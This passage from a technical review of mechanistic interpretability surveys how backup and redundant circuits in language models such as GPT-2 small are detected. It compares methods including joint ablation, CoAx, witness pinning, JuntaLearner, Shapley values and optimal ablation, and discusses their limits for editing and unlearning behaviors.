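Some evidence points against a single mechanism. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven choices an analyst must make when looking for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, such as how to ablate edges and how to measure the result. Of the resulting combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their edges. The most common conclusion, from 41% of the circuits, was that the behavior is mainly in early layers, and the next most common, from 28%, was that it is in late layers.

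Mahale argues that these circuits are distinct mechanisms because they succeed on different prompts. Their Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But a third of the circuits had just ten edges, and the smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, barely better than chance. Disagreement between circuits that perform near chance isn't evidence of two working mechanisms. The most accurate circuits were right about 95% of the time, so their low kappa means only that their rare mistakes fell on different prompts.

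Researchers can also search directly for a second mechanism. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit that distinguishes living from nonliving things, then ran the same search on the rest of the model. In four models, the search found almost nothing that could reproduce the behavior. This is good evidence against a compact backup, although the paper notes that a backup could involve many more edges or appear only with different prompts.

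### Editing and removing a behavior

A researcher who wants to remove a behavior needs a complete circuit, because deleting a minimal faithful one leaves any backup in place. Changing an answer can require intervening on far fewer components. In November 2026, Yavuz asked three small language models questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate step above the right answer. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect.

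Most of these edits were larger than necessary. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. If disturbing either subset is enough to lose the right answer, then the answer depends on both, as a fire depends on both the match and the oxygen. This is closer to the opposite of redundancy, so it doesn't show that the model has several ways to produce the answer.

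The number of ways to change an answer also depends on how strongly the model prefers it. Separate subsets changed the answer in 13 of 15 cases where its original lead was under 4 logits, but in only 4 of 13 where the lead was larger. Yavuz chose this cutoff after seeing some of the data, so the exact figures are tentative.

An edit can also change an answer without removing the knowledge behind it. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero cut a model's lead for the right answer by 27% on questions about capital cities. Replacing the neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons seem to supply a nearly constant signal that the model depends on for all such questions, so deleting them to remove one fact would also impair the model's answers about other capitals.

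When removing a component fails to stop a behavior, a backup circuit is only one possible reason. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) reports that a model still showed an unwanted behavior 88% of the time when four of its internal features were set to zero during text generation. Further training with those features held at zero reduced this to 0%. The paper attributes the first result to redundant circuits, but both results would also make sense if the features had never caused the behavior and the further training removed it. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) found that examples that were hard to unlearn relied on many scattered edges, while easy ones relied on a small set that the model reused. The scattered edges could be backups, or each could contribute a small share.

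*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) proves that no finite set of deterministic tests that observe only inputs and outputs can certify that a behavior has been removed, because the behavior may survive in an arbitrarily small region of inputs. The paper instead offers a mathematical guarantee that disabling a circuit removes a skill for every input in a chosen region. Because the guarantee covers the edited model's behavior, it would also rule out a backup that restores the skill in that region.

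Such a guarantee would not cover later edits. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026), erasing a fact about the Eiffel Tower from Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, raised the loss on that fact from 0.05 to 8.91. After two more edits erased unrelated facts, the loss fell to 4.85. This is equivalent to a rise in probability from about 0.01% to 0.8%, so the model had recovered only a little of the fact. The paper recommends rechecking earlier removals after every new edit.

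## Methods that search for redundant components

To remove a behavior completely, researchers have to find components that look dispensable when tested one at a time. Methods for finding them differ mainly in how many combinations of components they test and how much the researcher must already know about the circuit.

### Ablating components together

The most direct method is to ablate components in groups and compare the combined effect with the sum of their separate effects. Gong and colleagues did this for the heads that GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification (IOI). The table shows how far the model's margin for the right name fell from its initial 2.57 logits.

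| Heads ablated | Sum of separate drops | Drop when ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Neither group looks redundant when tested alone, because ablating its heads together does slightly less damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each one separately. The redundancy appears only when heads from both groups are ablated.

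Testing every combination of heads is impossible, because the 144 heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 9 × 10¹⁵ sets of eleven. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found the backup heads only because they already knew which heads to remove first.

A greedy search needs no such knowledge. It ablates the component whose removal does the most damage, measures the rest again, and repeats. But as with training examples, if two components are each fully sufficient, removing either one alone does no damage, so the search has no basis for choosing either.

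Researchers can also work in the opposite direction, deleting components from the full model as long as the behavior survives. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) compares what such searches guarantee about the remaining circuit.

| Guarantee | Number of tests for n components |
|---|---|
| At least one part is indispensable | grows with log n |
| Every single part is indispensable | grows with n² |
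| No group of parts is removable | grows with n, if adding parts never breaks a working circuit |
| No smaller circuit works | exponential in the worst case for every known method |

A circuit can fail when any one part is removed but still work when a certain pair is removed together. In an example from Hadad and colleagues, a network combines its components' outputs with exclusive-or, and a circuit contains one component that outputs the right answer and two that output the same irrelevant input. The two irrelevant outputs cancel, so deleting one of them breaks the circuit but deleting both does not. A single pass of deletions avoids this problem if adding parts never breaks a working circuit. Language models may not meet that condition, since adding a head that suppresses the answer can break a circuit that worked without it.

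Hadad and colleagues find the smallest circuit using blocking sets, groups of components whose removal breaks the behavior whatever else remains. If a behavior needs R and either P or Q, then R alone is a blocking set, and so are P and Q together. Every working circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set, and the smallest set that does so is the smallest circuit. Finding it is an instance of the minimum hitting set problem, which is NP-complete. A cleverer method is unlikely to avoid this difficulty, because for any collection of groups, one could build a network that works only if at least one member of each group is active. A fast way to find smallest circuits would therefore also solve every hitting set problem quickly.

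Blocking sets are more useful than the smallest circuit for finding redundancy. The smallest circuit contains R and only one of the two alternatives, P or Q, while the blocking set of P and Q contains both. Hadad and colleagues listed blocking sets of up to three components in small image classifiers. Their method proves that a circuit matches the model over a continuous range of inputs or activations. Finding one circuit with this guarantee took 3 to 90 minutes on average, depending on the model. They say the verification software can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

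### Conditional co-ablation

In July 2026, Gong and colleagues proposed a method that avoids the search through combinations by starting from a primary set, meaning components that the researcher already knows produce the behavior. Conditional co-ablation, or CoAx, looks for components that matter more once the primary set is gone:

1. Ablate each remaining component in the intact model and record how the logits change.
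2. Ablate the whole primary set.
3. Ablate each remaining component again, with the primary set still missing, and record how the logits change.
4. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second.

The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its original probability. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore counts as no change, since it doesn't affect the probabilities.

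The score's sign should help separate backups from suppressors, because a backup's effect grows when the primary set is missing, while the effect of a head that suppresses the primary set's answer should shrink.

Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a component's effect includes every interaction between that component and the primary set. With three primary heads, there are seven such interactions: three with one head, three with two and one with all three. CoAx measures their total without separating them. CoAx needed 283 model evaluations for the 141 candidate heads in the IOI experiment. Scoring all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B on 48 prompts took six minutes on one GPU.

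They also prove that a backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in the intact model. In the proof, q is 1 if the primary set is present and 0 if it is missing, b is the backup's activation, and the size of the answer's signal is:

q + (1 − q) × b

When q is 1, the signal is 1 regardless of b, so ablating the backup has no effect and its gradient is zero. When q is 0, the signal equals b, so the answer depends entirely on the backup. Ablating an irrelevant component with the same activation as the backup also has no effect in the intact model, and its gradient is also zero, but ablating it still has no effect after the primary set is removed.

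The expression multiplies out to q + b − qb, the formula for an OR gate. The "dormant" backup has an activation of 1 in the intact model. The proof therefore applies both to two active causes that overdetermine the answer and to a backup whose contribution the primary set blocks. CoAx gives a positive score in both cases and can't distinguish them.

### How well it recovers the IOI backups

Gong and colleagues gave CoAx the three name movers as the primary set and checked how highly it ranked the eight documented backups. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would have an expected AUC of 0.5.

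| Ranking based on | Needs the primary set | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | no | 0.603 |
| Adapted AtP* in the intact model | no | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after removing the primary set | yes | 0.758 |
| Correlation with the primary heads' activity | yes | 0.93 |
| Difference between AtP* scores before and after removal | yes | 0.938 |
| CoAx | yes | 0.941 |

Much of the gap between 0.665 and 0.941 comes from knowing the primary set. A search for heads that are active on the same prompts as the name movers does nearly as well, without ablating anything. This result doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only scores calculated from one component at a time.

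A ranking with a high AUC can also have errors at the top, because most heads are easy to rule out. Only four of the eight heads that CoAx ranked highest were documented backups. The other four could also be backups, since the documented list may be incomplete. To test the selected heads as a group, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers while holding the selected heads at their outputs from the normal run. Holding them fixed lowered the margin by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and an average of 0.27 for random heads.

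The researchers also checked whether removing any important heads would reveal the same backups. From 5,000 random triples of heads, they chose the 16 triples that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall effect on the output. Using these triples as the primary set gave an average AUC of about 0.40. The result therefore depends on removing the right heads, and starting from the wrong ones will give a misleading ranking.

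An incomplete primary set is less of a problem than one that includes unrelated heads. A set with only one name mover head still gave an AUC of 0.94, while adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered the AUC to 0.74.

Outside this circuit, the evidence is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared CoAx scores with each head's measured contribution to repair in 12 further tests, covering four kinds of primary heads. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of them but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, they removed four induction heads plus ten heads that CoAx selected. This damaged the copying of repeated text more than removing the same four heads plus ten random ones. But choosing the next ten induction heads did more damage than CoAx's selection in three of the eight models, and AtP*, which ignored the primary set, did about as well as CoAx on average.

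### Backups that hardly respond

These results seem to conflict with the finding of Vaidyanathan and colleagues that three of the eight documented backups (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0) have almost the same effect whether or not the name movers are working.

The position of the heads explains part of this. Two of the name movers are in layer 9 and the third is in layer 10. A head receives input only from earlier layers, so neither L9H0 nor L9H7, another documented backup, can respond to the loss of any name mover. The name movers therefore can't have kept these two heads from acting, and any interaction must arise in later layers, where the heads' outputs are combined.

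Another difference between the two studies is that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the margin between the two names, whereas CoAx measures changes across the whole vocabulary. For each documented backup, less than 1% of the effect that Gong and colleagues measured was along the direction that separates the two names. A head could therefore score highly on CoAx without becoming more important to the margin.

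Another result from Gong and colleagues supports this explanation. When they divided each head's second effect by its first instead of subtracting, all eight backups ranked in the top 20. So by this measure, even the three unresponsive heads must have grown in importance relative to most other heads.

The type of ablation also differed. CoAx normally sets outputs to zero, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced them with outputs from a prompt with three unrelated names. On that prompt, a name mover may still copy a name, and its output might keep some backups inactive. Gong and colleagues replaced outputs with averages, random noise or values from other positions and prompts, and the AUC stayed between 0.94 and 0.97. The replacement value doesn't seem to affect the overall ranking much, but they didn't test prompts with unrelated names.

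When measured by the margin, the backups' average effect increases in both studies. Gong and colleagues found that the average effect of ablating a backup rose from about 0.05 to 0.10 logits after they removed the name movers. In the data from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the average rise was 0.13, and about four fifths of it came from two heads, L10H2 and L11H2. The average can rise even if several heads don't respond at all. The choice of metric is probably the main source of the apparent conflict, but confirming this would take a head-by-head comparison with both metrics and both kinds of ablation.

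### Averaging over witnesses

CoAx removes the working component and then looks for the backup. A researcher could instead measure the working component's effect while holding the backup fixed as a witness, but may not know which component is the backup.

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, propose averaging over many possible witnesses instead of searching for one that works. In the rock-throwing case, the possible witnesses for Suzy's throw are two later variables, whether her rock hits and whether Billy's does. We can hold neither, either one or both at their actual values, and her throw has an effect only when we hold "Billy hits" alone. If all four choices are equally likely, her average effect is 1/4. Billy's is 0 because his throw has no effect under any of its possible witnesses.

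Sampling witnesses gives an estimate of this average without an exhaustive search. Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the average is positive exactly when the event is a cause under Halpern's theory. The main risk, which they acknowledge, is that a sample may miss the witnesses that reveal an effect if there are only a few of them.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) applied this idea to language models. Its measure, the witness-integrated set effect (WISE), patches a set of heads while pinning some later heads, called witnesses, to their values from the original run, then averages over many choices of patched heads and witnesses. On the IOI task, ordinary noising made the backups appear more important than the name movers, with an effect of 0.74 against 0.14. When witnesses were pinned, the name movers had the larger effect,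 at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

Pinning reveals preemption but not overdetermination, because a second component that was already sufficient stays active, like the match in Halpern's forest fire example. WISE can still detect overdetermination when a random set includes both components, because it patches them together.

### JuntaLearner

Averaging over random sets takes too many runs for a large model. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues therefore built JuntaLearner to learn which sets are worth testing. It gives every head an adjustable probability of selection. At each step, it draws several sets of heads, patches them and measures how far the margin falls. It then uses gradients to raise the probabilities of heads that make the margin fall further.

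The sets shrink during training, on GPT-2 small from 20 heads to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1. Large sets can reveal heads that matter only in combination, and smaller ones help identify which heads were responsible. But before training has changed the probabilities, a set of 20 includes a given pair of heads only about 2% of the time, and a given group of five about once in 31,000 draws. JuntaLearner is therefore unlikely to find a large group of fully redundant heads unless removing part of the group already does some damage.

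Two of the metrics in *Slaying the Hydra* test what happens when researchers remove a circuit. They both start from the margin lost when the circuit's heads take their values from the other prompt:

kill = margin lost by patching the circuit / margin lost by patching every candidate head

net = kill on the target task − average kill on other tasks

The remaining heads respond normally, so a circuit that leaves out an effective backup gets a low kill score. The net score penalizes circuits whose patching also harms performance on other tasks. For example, if patching a circuit removes 0.8 of the effect on the target task and an average of 0.3 on the others, its net score is 0.5. The formula caps the kill score on the target task at 1 and counts improvements on other tasks as zero.

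The two metrics can give very different results. On Qwen3-1.7B, circuits from EAP-IG, a gradient-based method, matched the best methods on kill in four of five tasks, but their net scores were negative in three. These circuits consisted mostly of heads that many tasks rely on.

The table gives averages over five tasks in each of three models: GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each score averages over circuit sizes and gives extra weight to small circuits.

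| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and metric | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching heads one at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Attribution patching (EAP) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner is barely better than patching heads one at a time. The tuned version does better, especially on net, but Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues chose the best of at least 24 configurations for each task and metric, which favors it. On these tasks, accounting for interactions seems to add little to exact single-head scores. JuntaLearner has a clearer advantage in speed on the largest model, Llama, where it took at most 16 minutes per task, compared with 97 for exact patching. It was slower than exact patching on the two smaller models.

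None of the three default settings pins any witnesses. In a statistical model fitted to the training runs, pinning every eligible witness was estimated to lower all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama, but by less than the uncertainty in the estimates. On Qwen3, pinning clearly lowered kill and faithfulness, but the circuits with the best net scores on all five tasks came from runs with pinned witnesses.

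Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues don't have a full explanation for this pattern, but pinning measures what a head contributed in the normal run, when its backups were held back, while kill measures what the model loses when the backups are free to respond. A learner trained with pinned backups can therefore score well by finding only the name movers, and its circuit will then do badly on kill because the backups take over.

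Holding every later head fixed also hides any effect an early head has through them, just as holding both hits fixed hides the effect of Suzy's throw.

### Shapley values and optimal ablation

Shapley values can be computed for components as well as for training examples. Gong and colleagues cite one such method, Neuron Shapley, which Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed in 2020.

The IOI results at the start of this section are enough to calculate Shapley values for the name movers and the backups as two groups. Removing the name movers lowers the margin by 0.28 if they are removed first and by 1.00 if they are removed after the backups, so their Shapley value is the average, 0.64. The backups' value is 0.66. Yet in the normal run, the name movers directly contributed 2.52 logits to the margin and the backups only 0.57. The Shapley values show that the two groups are about equally important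 to the model's resilience, but not which group contributed more in the normal run.

In a simpler case from Urbaniak and colleagues, a bank rejects all women and checks credit scores only for men. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. SHAP, a popular tool based on Shapley values, tends to divide responsibility about equally between her gender and her credit score, although the bank never looked at her score.

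Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson proposed optimal ablation in 2024 to address a different problem. Replacing a component's output with zero or an average removes information, but it can also pass a misleading value to later layers. Optimal ablation instead replaces the output with the constant that least reduces the model's average performance.

Suppose that A and B both output 1 on the same half of the prompts and 0 on the rest, and the model computes A + B − AB, which is correct when it equals 1 if either component outputs 1 and 0 otherwise. Replacing A with its average of 0.5 makes the output 0.5 on prompts where it should be 0. The replacement value causes this error, since B still carries all the information. Optimal ablation replaces A with 0 instead, and the model makes no mistakes. This correctly shows that the model doesn't need A, but it makes a redundant component look even more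 like an irrelevant one. To detect the redundancy, researchers would have to apply optimal ablation to A and B together.

### Telling overdetermination from preemption

After joint ablation or CoAx identifies a redundant pair, researchers can remove the first component and compare the second component's output before and after the removal. If the second component's output was already sufficient and doesn't change, both components were active causes. If the second component produces the needed signal only after the removal, the first had preempted it.

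In the IOI circuit, Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers raised the direct contribution of the eight backups from 0.57 to 1.68 logits. About a third of the larger figure was already present in the normal run, and the rest appeared only after the removal.

The table shows what each method would find if either of two components were fully sufficient for a behavior. In the preemption column, one component produces the behavior and keeps the other inactive.

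| Method | What it requires | Detects overdetermination | Detects preemption | Tells them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation, including optimal ablation | a test of each component | no | no | no |
| Greedy joint ablation | repeated tests of each component | no | no | no |
| Exhaustive joint ablation | a test of every combination | yes | yes | no |
| Shapley values | many sampled combinations | yes | yes | no |
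| JuntaLearner without witnesses | a fixed number of training steps | if it draws both components together | if it draws both components together | no |
| CoAx | a known primary set | yes | yes | no |
| CoAx with a comparison of outputs | a known primary set | yes | yes | yes |
| Ablation with a pinned witness | a suitable witness | no | yes, finds the working component | yes, for a known pair |
| Denoising | a prompt without the behavior | yes | finds only the working component | yes, for a known pair |
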